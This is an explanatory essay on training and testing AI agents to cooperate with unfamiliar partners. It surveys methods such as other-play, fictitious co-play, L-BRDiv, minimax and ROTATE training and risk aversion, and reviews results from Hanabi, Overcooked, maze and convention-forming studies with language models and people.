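In Hanabi, basic other-play agents scored about 8 points less with separately trained partners than with the partners they trained with. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties like this may be the cause, rather than insufficient training. They add a rule for breaking ties, prove that the result is optimal when agents share no labels, and confirm this in two small games. However, all the designers have to use the same tie-breaking rule, which is an arbitrary convention of the kind that zero-shot coordination is meant to avoid. They therefore propose a stricter problem, in which designers may share general ideas about training but no code, parameters or random seeds, and leave its formal definition to future work.

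Other-play has a narrow partner class, made up of agents whose designers used the same method, listed the same symmetries and broke ties in the same way. An other-play agent earns nothing with a partner that always pulls lever 3. The method also ignores helpful labels. For example, a retailer and a haulier both know which delivery slot is the earliest, and could both choose it without any training.

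### Training with a varied population

A developer who expects more varied partners can train the AI with many of them. In fictitious co-play, which DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, the developer first runs self-play several times from different random starting points. The developer also saves copies from earlier in each run, when the agents were less skilled, and then trains the AI with the whole collection. (The name resembles fictitious play, but the AI doesn't have to count its partner's moves.)

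Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023) point out in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* that random starts don't guarantee enough variety. Suppose there are ten equally good labels and each run settles on one at random. Ten runs will cover only 6.5 labels on average, and it takes about 29 runs to cover all ten.

More runs may not help if one convention gives a higher payoff than another, as A does in the coordination game. Agents that start out undecided will all learn A. The less skilled copies might play A only 60% of the time, but A is still the best reply to them. The AI would then never practice with a haulier that insists on B.

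### How many partners are enough?

Rahman and colleagues argue that developers should choose training partners based on the responses those partners require. A coverage set is a set of strategies that includes at least one best response to every possible partner. It is a minimum coverage set if removing any strategy would leave some partner without a best response.

In a single round of the N-label game, the best response to any partner is to name the label that partner is most likely to name. The N strategies "always name label 1", "always name label 2" and so on therefore form a coverage set. All N are needed because, for example, only "always name label 7" is a best response to a partner that always names label 7. A minimum coverage set has exactly N members, so the AI needs to practice with at least N partners, one for each label.

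The size of a minimum coverage set depends more on the game than on the number of partners. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best response to every partner, so a single strategy is enough. In a ten-round game with two labels, a partner might follow any of 1,024 sequences, and no strategy can match two different sequences perfectly, so the set needs at least 1,024 strategies.

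Even if the AI has the right response available, it still has to recognize its partner, which it can't do in a single round. Rahman and colleagues therefore let their AI carry what it has learned about a partner from one episode to the next.

The L-BRDiv algorithm looks for only K members of the minimum coverage set, since the full set is often too large to find. It trains K pairs of a partner and a response to it, so that each pair gets as much reward as possible together. Each partner must do better with its own response than with any other, by at least a small margin, and each response must do better with its own partner than with any other. The algorithm raises the penalty for breaking a condition until the pairs satisfy it, then lowers the penalty towards zero.

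Earlier methods, BRDiv and LIPO, also reward pairs for doing well together and badly with others, but with a fixed weight α on the difference. Rahman and colleagues show why this can fail in a game where two robots each walk to a corner of a grid. Both receive the same payoff:

| | Partner at A | Partner at B | Partner at C | Partner at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI at A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| AI at B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
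| AI at C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| AI at D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

A minimum coverage set has four members, one for each corner. With one pair at each corner, the pairs earn 36 in total and the mismatched combinations earn 48, so LIPO scores this population 36 − 48α. Two pairs at A and two at B score 40 − 40α, which is higher for every positive α. LIPO therefore gives a higher score to a population in which no agent goes to C or D, and so does BRDiv. An AI that has only learned to go to A or B will earn 6 with a partner at C, instead of the 8 it could have earned.

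L-BRDiv found all four corners in this game. In a task where two agents collect three objects, it found four or five of the six possible orders, more than the other methods. Rahman and colleagues then tested the resulting AIs with hand-written partners, using 6 to 15 types per task. L-BRDiv did best in three of the four tasks and tied with BRDiv in the other, a version of the corner game in which every mismatch earns zero. Rahman and colleagues don't prove that the K strategies L-BRDiv finds belong to a minimum coverage set, and the developer still has to choose K.

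### Preparing for the worst partner

Developers usually train the AI with each partner in the set equally often. This gives the best average over that mixture but guarantees little about any single partner. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) instead changes the mixture during training so that the AI spends more time with the partners it finds hardest to work with, which amounts to searching for the least favorable prior.

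"Trouble" can mean a low payoff or a high regret. With Φ as the set of training partners, the two aims are

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\phi\in\Phi}\ V(\pi,\phi)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\pi}\ \max_{\phi\in\Phi}\ \big[V(\mathrm{BR}(\phi),\phi)-V(\pi,\phi)\big]$$

Like policy regret, this regret takes the partner's reactions into account.

One round of the coordination game with three hauliers shows how the aims differ. One haulier always plays A, one always plays B, and the third refuses every delivery, so the AI earns nothing with the third whatever it does.

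| AI's chance of playing A | Payoff with A haulier | Payoff with B haulier | Payoff with refuser | Lowest payoff | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 4/3 |
| 2/3 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The lowest payoff is zero in every row, so maximizing it gives the AI no reason to prefer any strategy. In training, the mixture would shift entirely to the refuser, and the AI would learn nothing. The refuser doesn't affect the highest regret, because even the best response to it earns zero. The AI minimizes its highest regret by playing A with probability 2/3.

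Villin and colleagues fix the payoff criterion by excluding partners with which every strategy earns the same. I don't think this goes far enough, because a partner that is almost useless causes nearly the same problem. Suppose the AI earns 0.01 with the third haulier when it plays A. Their rule no longer excludes this haulier, but maximizing the lowest payoff now makes the AI play A about 99% of the time, so it gives up almost everything it could earn with the B haulier.

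Measuring regret has its own cost, since the developer must first train a best response to every partner in the set.

If training fully succeeds, either method gives the best possible worst case over the training partners. Villin and colleagues also prove a guarantee for partners that resemble the training partners. If every real partner is within distance ε of some training partner, the lowest payoff over T rounds drops by at most ½εT² times the largest payoff in a round. For example, a partner that cooperates 75% of the time is at distance 0.5 from a training partner that always cooperates.

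They tested this with a three-round prisoner's dilemma whose largest payoff is 5, using nine training partners and 512 new ones within a distance of 0.5. The formula allows the guaranteed payoff of 3 to drop by 11.25, so it gives no useful guarantee in this game. In practice, the lowest payoff stayed at 3.

The AI that maximized its lowest payoff did so by preparing for a partner that always defects. It rarely trained with other partners and had not learned how to respond to cooperation, so its highest regret with the new partners was 9. The AI that minimized regret had a lowest payoff of 2.78 and a highest regret of 4.35. The AI trained with equal weighting had a lowest payoff of 2.48 and a highest regret of 5.63.

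The second experiment used a cooking game in which two players earn 20 for each soup they deliver. The table shows results with partners that the AIs had not met in training:

| How the AI met its training partners | Average payoff | Lowest payoff | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture that lowers its payoff | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| Mixture that raises its regret | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
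| All partners equally often | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |
| Copies of itself only | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 |

The payoff criterion did better here than the small example would suggest. Villin and colleagues suspect that their estimates of the best responses were too rough for the regret criterion to work well. The changing mixtures also seem to have made learning easier, since both criteria beat equal weighting even on the average over the training partners, which equal weighting is designed to maximize. Part of their advantage may therefore come from faster learning rather than from preparing for the worst case. Each method had only three training runs.

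### Partners built to find weaknesses

A fixed set of partners can't reveal weaknesses that none of its members trigger. ROTATE, a method from Wang and colleagues, keeps creating new partners. It trains a partner with which the current AI has high regret, adds it to the collection, trains the AI with the whole collection, and repeats. The AI meets all the partners equally often, rather than mostly those with the highest regret, because some regret is unavoidable when two partners follow conflicting conventions, and the AI could get stuck on such partners.

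A partner trained only to cause regret may be useless. In an example from the paper, the AI chooses A or B and the partner chooses X or Y. If the partner chooses X, the team earns 5 whatever the AI does. If the partner chooses Y, the team earns 1 when the AI chooses A and 0 when it chooses B. X causes no regret because the AI's choice doesn't affect what the team earns, so this partner chooses Y, and the team never earns more than 1.

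ROTATE therefore also rewards the partner for what it could earn with its best response, with a weight λ. If the AI currently plays B, X now scores 5λ and Y scores 1 + λ, so the partner prefers X as long as λ is above 1/4. Wang and colleagues prove a general version:

$$V(\mathrm{BR}(\phi),\phi)\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1}R^{\max}+\frac{1}{\lambda+1}R^{\min}$$

R^max is the most any partner could earn with its best response, and R^min is the least any partner could earn with the current AI. In the example these are 5 and 0, so λ = 1 guarantees at least 2.5 and λ = 4 guarantees at least 4.

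A partner can satisfy this bound and still behave like a grim trigger. Wang and colleagues describe a kitchen robot that cooks well but stops for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. The robot's best response keeps its distance and so never makes the robot stop, while the AI may do so on every attempt. ROTATE discourages this behavior by also measuring regret and competence from situations that arise partway through play, including ones that only the AI reaches. A second theorem bounds the partner's average competence over these situations.

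In a five-round test game, either agent could end play at once by choosing a sabotage move. Partners trained on regret from the start of the game chose it almost every time in more than a third of the possible situations, while ROTATE's partners almost never chose it.

Wang and colleagues compared ROTATE with six other methods on a foraging task and five kitchens, giving every method the same amount of practice. They used 9 to 13 unfamiliar partners per task. Some of the results:

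| Method | Foraging (% of apples eaten) | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 89.5 | 175.1 | 251.7 | 107.0 |
| Fictitious co-play | 77.9 | 129.0 | 181.6 | 83.1 |
| BRDiv | 77.2 | 100.3 | 175.0 | 87.2 |
| Partners that minimize payoff | 19.0 | 107.9 | 258.6 | 36.3 |

ROTATE came first in every task except Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook has everything needed to work alone. An AI that has learned to expect no help does well there, but it does very badly in foraging, where the agents have to cooperate. Fictitious co-play did best with test partners from ordinary independent training, probably because it trained with similar partners.

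More competent training partners weren't always better. A moderate competence weight gave the best results with unfamiliar partners in one kitchen, while higher weights kept helping in foraging. The theorems limit how incompetent the training partners can be, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't prove this limit makes the AI a better learner. Training each new partner and its best response from scratch also takes a lot of computation.

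### Partners that might stop helping

In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) train agents without a population of partners. They attribute many failures with new partners to free-riding, where one agent learns to leave the costly work to the other. When two free-riders from separate training runs are paired, they get nothing done.

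Their method trains each agent against an imagined partner that tries to lower its payoff but pays a price for departing from what the real training partner does. The agent's adjusted payoff is

$$U^{\tau}(x,y)\ =\ \min_{p}\ \Big[\,U(x,p)+\frac1\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p,y)\Big]$$

Here x is the agent's strategy, y is the partner's and p is the imagined partner's. KL is a standard measure of how far p is from y. When τ is close to zero, the penalty for moving p away from y is so large that the agent expects its partner to play y. When τ is very large, the agent prepares for the worst case, as it would with a security strategy.

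In one of their examples, two agents each earn 1 if at least one of them works, and working costs 0.4. If the partner works 95% of the time, an agent can expect 0.95 from idling and 0.6 from working, so an ordinary learner stays idle. With τ = 10, the adjusted payoff from idling falls to about 0.30, because the imagined partner almost never works. Working still earns 0.6, so the agent works.

Qu and colleagues measure free-riding as the difference between the two agents' expected costs. They prove that in symmetric two-player games of this kind, free-riding cannot exceed δ once risk aversion τ is greater than C/δ², where C depends on the game. Halving δ therefore quadruples the threshold for τ.

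A second theorem shows that more risk aversion raises the shared reward in games where that reward depends on total effort. In one example, two robots push an object towards a target that needs a total force of 1, and each is penalised for its own effort. With the paper's settings, ordinary agents push with an average force of 1/3 each. At τ = 1 they push with 0.4 each, which gives the best joint result once effort is counted. As τ approaches 2, they push with close to 0.5 each, and the extra effort outweighs the extra progress.

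In a simplified kitchen where moving carried a small penalty, ordinary training produced free-riding in all 30 runs. Agents trained with risk aversion shared the work, did about as well with unfamiliar partners as with their training partners, and outperformed agents trained with fictitious co-play. In a game of tag, risk-averse agents did slightly worse in training but better with unfamiliar teammates and runners. Risk aversion also helped warehouse robots trained in groups of four perform much better in groups of ten.

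Qu and colleagues also trained small language models to debate arithmetic word problems in pairs. They counted an answer as right only if both models settled on it. When they paired models of different sizes, risk aversion raised accuracy by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points. The models became harder to mislead and better at persuading a mistaken partner.

The method prepares an AI for partners that do less than expected, but it doesn't help the AI choose among equally good conventions. In the one-round N-label game, if one pair can settle on label 3, then by symmetry another pair can settle on label 5, and an agent from the first pair will fail to match an agent from the second. If the agents are so risk-averse that they don't settle on any label, they have to name labels at random and match only 1/N of the time.

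## How well do AIs cooperate with partners they were not built for?

Developers can check their training by testing the AI with partners they left out of it. The score depends heavily on where these partners come from. Results from the card game Hanabi show that an AI can do almost perfectly with one set of unfamiliar partners and fail badly with another.

### One game, several kinds of stranger

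In Hanabi, players give each other hints about their hidden cards, and a hint works only if the giver and receiver interpret it the same way. A perfect game scores 25, and a team that makes three mistakes scores 0. Many online players follow the H-group conventions, a published collection of rules for giving and interpreting hints.

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) used about 148,000 games by such players to build four test partners that imitate people, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. They trained networks to predict a human player's next move, then improved them through self-play with a penalty for drifting from human play. In games held back from training, the two-player imitators' first choice matched the human's move 63% of the time. Outside developers can't download the imitators, but they can play 1,000 games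 with them after registering an experiment.

Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, tested AIs with the two-player imitators and with a bot that Hanabi enthusiasts programmed to follow the H-group rules. These are the average scores:

| AI | Its own copy | Separately made copy | Imitators of people | Rule-following bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
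| Self-play with more random moves in training | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| The same, given the basic H-group rules | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |

(Off-belief learning trains an agent to read earlier moves as if its partner had made them at random, which keeps private codes from forming.)

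The second row shows why relying on a single test is risky. Agents from separate training runs cooperate almost perfectly with each other, and this is the test researchers most often use to compare methods. Yet the same agents lose more than half their score when paired with the imitators and over four-fifths when paired with the bot.

The H-group rules helped Claude's program a great deal with the bot, but not with the imitators, even though the imitators learned from people who follow H-group conventions. One likely reason is that those people mix basic and advanced techniques, while Claude and the bot used only the basic ones.

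Average scores also don't show how agents fail. On the original leaderboard, other-play averaged 13.9 with the imitators but had a median of 19, so it usually did well and sometimes lost all its points. The language model DeepSeek-R1, which chose each move directly, averaged 5.4, or 9.9 when its prompt included the conventions.

### Programs written by language models

Claude Fable 5.1 had two hours to write and test a program that then played Hanabi without further help from the model. It could test the program with a copy or with other partners it wrote, but it never saw what other runs had produced.

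Chirra and colleagues used the same method in Overcooked V2, where two cooks share a kitchen and sometimes only one of them knows the recipe. The original Overcooked is an older test of cooperation with people. Micah Carroll and colleagues showed in 2019 that agents trained there by self-play did much worse with people than with their own copies. In the new version, a correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. The table averages the results over six kitchens:

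| Method | Its own copy | Separately made copy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 | 188 |
| Other-play | 142 | 15 | 127 |
| Fictitious co-play | 58 | 16 | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89 | 66 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 | 9 |

Programs written by different firms' models also worked together, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 made the best mixed pair. This is a large change from the failures Hayler and colleagues found with GPT-5.2 and its contemporaries. Better models and the chance to revise each explain part of the change. Revising improved on the first attempt in all 30 comparisons that Chirra and colleagues made.

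The gap also depended on the instructions. The researchers had told each model that its program would meet independently made partners. When they instead asked for the highest score with a copy, the more capable models wrote programs with a *larger* gap. Greater ability lets a model specialize more for whichever partner it is told to expect.

I find the evidence fairly convincing that the models weren't just using memorized solutions to the benchmark. Claude Fable 5.1 could name all six kitchens, but GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any and did nearly as well. In two kitchens designed for the study, Claude's programs scored 76 and 80 with their own copies and 64 and 75 with separately made ones. Self-play scores fell from 90 to 31 and from 80 to 36 in the same comparison. This doesn't rule out that models from different firms coordinate because they learned from much of the same text, which would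 make them less independent of each other than their different makers suggest.

### Models that have to talk

Two models in conversation must agree on conventions as they go. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave each of two models a map of the same maze with about half the cells hidden, and the pair had to agree on every step. Most of the 32 models could at least partly solve such mazes alone, but almost all of them did worse when paired with a copy of themselves. In one pair of Grok 3 copies, one gave coordinates as row and column and the other read them as column and row. Neither noticed at first, because the start and goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order.

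In mixed pairs, the score depended on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did, on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal. When o3 opened, it defined a coordinate system and asked for the missing cells, but when it spoke second, it tended to copy its partner's vaguer style. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each did better when paired with a copy of itself than when paired with each other.

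*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 32 tasks and 11 models from seven providers. The weakest models lost about half of their solo success when they had to work with a copy of themselves, and stronger ones lost less. In failed conversations, models more often stated facts that neither had been given, failed to ask for information they lacked, failed to combine their two views, or accepted an answer without checking it. A prompt that warned against all four habits recovered a substantial part of the loss.

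Sun and colleagues found that the loss for mixed pairs was closer to the stronger model's loss than to the midpoint between the two models' losses. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Hanabi teams that combined Grok 3 Mini with o4-mini scored between the two models' own scores of 14.9 and 11.3. But some of the mixed pairs in the maze task did worse than either model did with a copy of itself, so a developer can't reliably predict a mixed pair's result from tests with copies.

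Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of partner. In the game where Alice signals whether she sees a cat or a dog, GPT-5.2 took the safe option about 75% of the time. When Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical copy, it took that option only about 5% of the time, although the copies had no consistent signal to rely on. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, stopped playing the game correctly when they received the same message.

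Hayler and colleagues suggest that developers agree to give their agents the same short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions. The instruction reduced GPT-5.2's failures in five of nine games, but it made agents too cautious in games where they needed to build a convention during play.

### Partners who are people

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, had pairs play 50 rounds of a game in which one partner described an abstract figure and the other picked it out of a grid. The partners swapped roles as they went. The AI was GPT-5, and the people didn't know whether their partner was human.

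| Pair | Correct in first ten rounds | Correct in last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% |

GPT-5 and people both form conventions when describing figures to a partner, but different ones. Human pairs soon settled on short comparisons such as "ice skater" and cut their messages from 20 words to 6. The copies of GPT-5 described geometric shapes in detail and still used 56 words per message at the end. When GPT-5 described a figure to a person, it was no more likely to reuse a description that had worked than one that had failed.

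The researchers then told GPT-5 to use short comparisons as people do. Its messages became as short as a person's, and 59% of its partners took it for a human. Accuracy rose a little but stayed well below that of human pairs. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners also need to interpret descriptions in similar ways, which GPT-5 doesn't learn by copying a style.

AIs can be better partners for people than other people are. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two AIs trained on human games played Hanabi with strangers and outscored human experts who had each played for more than 500 hours. The AIs generally did better with non-experts, while the experts did better with one another. An average score with human partners therefore depends on which people take part.

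Language models may be poor substitutes for people in cooperation tests, though they appeal to developers because tests with people are slow and expensive. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated much more when they kept the same partner than when partners changed. Most of the open models in the study either cooperated a lot in both conditions or cooperated more when partners changed, so an AI tested with them would face partners that don't respond to this difference as people do. The Hanabi imitators are supported by better evidence, but Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate check is to have the imitators play with real people.

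### Partners with interests of their own

In all the games above, both agents share a goal. The Melting Pot suite adds conflict between agents' goals. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced about 85 test scenarios with background partners trained by reinforcement learning. The AI has access to the environment before the test but has not encountered these partners.

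*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that applied the same idea to language models. In the contest, 25 teams built agents around one small model, Gemma 2 9B. The agents haggled over prices, organized strikes and negotiated alliances. The organizers wrote the background characters to follow familiar human patterns, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. In some scenarios copies of the tested agent were the majority, and in others a single copy interacted with unfamiliar partners.

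The final round used 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen. The agents averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible score) to 1 (the best), and only five clearly beat a simple baseline. Several teams reported much higher scores in the public scenarios, so they may have fitted their agents to the characters they could practice with. Newer models would probably do better, but the contest tested only one.

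*GT-HarmBench* (2026) paired 15 models with one another in prisoner's dilemmas, Chicken and similar games, and scored them by total welfare. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.64 with itself and 0.58 with the other models, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.46 with itself and 0.47 with the others. A small gap isn't necessarily a good sign, because a model that defects against its own copy has little room to score lower with other models. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best partner for 12 of the 15 models, and Grok 4.1 Fast was the worst for 14.

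*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-round dilemmas. Repeating the game made them cooperate, but much of that cooperation disappeared when their partners kept changing. This suggests that if the retailer's AI has learned to cooperate with one haulier over many deliveries, it may not cooperate when it deals with a different haulier each day. In the study, contracts and third-party mediators worked better than repetition.

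### What thirty successes establish

Suppose the retailer's AI succeeds with all of 30 haulier AIs drawn at random. If it would fail with a share p of all such hauliers, the chance of 30 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. That chance is 5% when p is 9.5%, so at 95% confidence the AI could still fail with almost one haulier in ten. The same calculation gives:

| Partners tested, with no failures | Failure rate that is still possible |
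|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single failure among the 30 would raise the limit from 9.5% to about 15%.

The number of partners matters here, and extra games with the same partner don't help. A thousand games with the two imitators for two-player Hanabi measure very precisely how an AI does with those two, but still cover only two partners. Chirra and colleagues report 30 pairings for each model, but these come from only six programs. If all 30 haulier AIs run on the same language model, they may behave almost like one partner.

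The calculation also assumes that the test partners come from the population the AI will later meet. If a fifth of the real hauliers come from a group the test didn't sample, the AI might fail with all of them, and its failure rate could be as high as about 28% instead of 9.5%. Populations of AIs also change quickly. *GT-HarmBench* covered 15 models, and providers had withdrawn two of them before some measurements could be repeated.

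Partners that react to the AI's release are even harder to test for, because no sample taken beforehand can include them. An AI that always gives in could pass a test with 30 reasonable hauliers, but we could infer little from the result about how it would do once developers replaced those hauliers with ones that bully it.

### Do proofs about small games matter?

These results might make a developer question the use of the theorems in earlier sections. The theorems concern payoff tables with a handful of moves, and their time allowances can run to billions of rounds. Yet GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 write programs that work together in a complicated kitchen, although no theorem implied that they would.

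I think this objection is right about most of the positive results. We learn almost nothing about an AI that negotiates in English from a guarantee about partners that remember two rounds. But the impossibility results still apply to large systems, because a large system can face a small game. If no algorithm can learn to match labels with every forgiving partner, then a language model can't either, however it is trained. We can only find out how often such partners turn up by observing.

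Testing also requires choosing a partner class. In Hanabi, a score of 24.4 is for play with separately trained copies, and a score of 4.4 is for play with a bot that follows human conventions. The phrase "cooperates with unseen partners" could describe either result. A reader can at least check whether the haulier's AI belongs to the class a theorem covers, but in most benchmarks the class is whatever partners the designers happened to train, program or recruit.

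Some benchmark designers have tried to make the choice of test partners less arbitrary. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) trains candidate partners to prefer many different behaviors, selects those that call for different best responses, and scores an AI by how close it comes to the best response to each partner. This is similar to how a theorem specifies a class of partners and a standard to measure against. But the candidates still come from a hand-written list of preferences, and Chirra and colleagues mostly avoid such generated partners because variety alone doesn't show that anyone will meet them.
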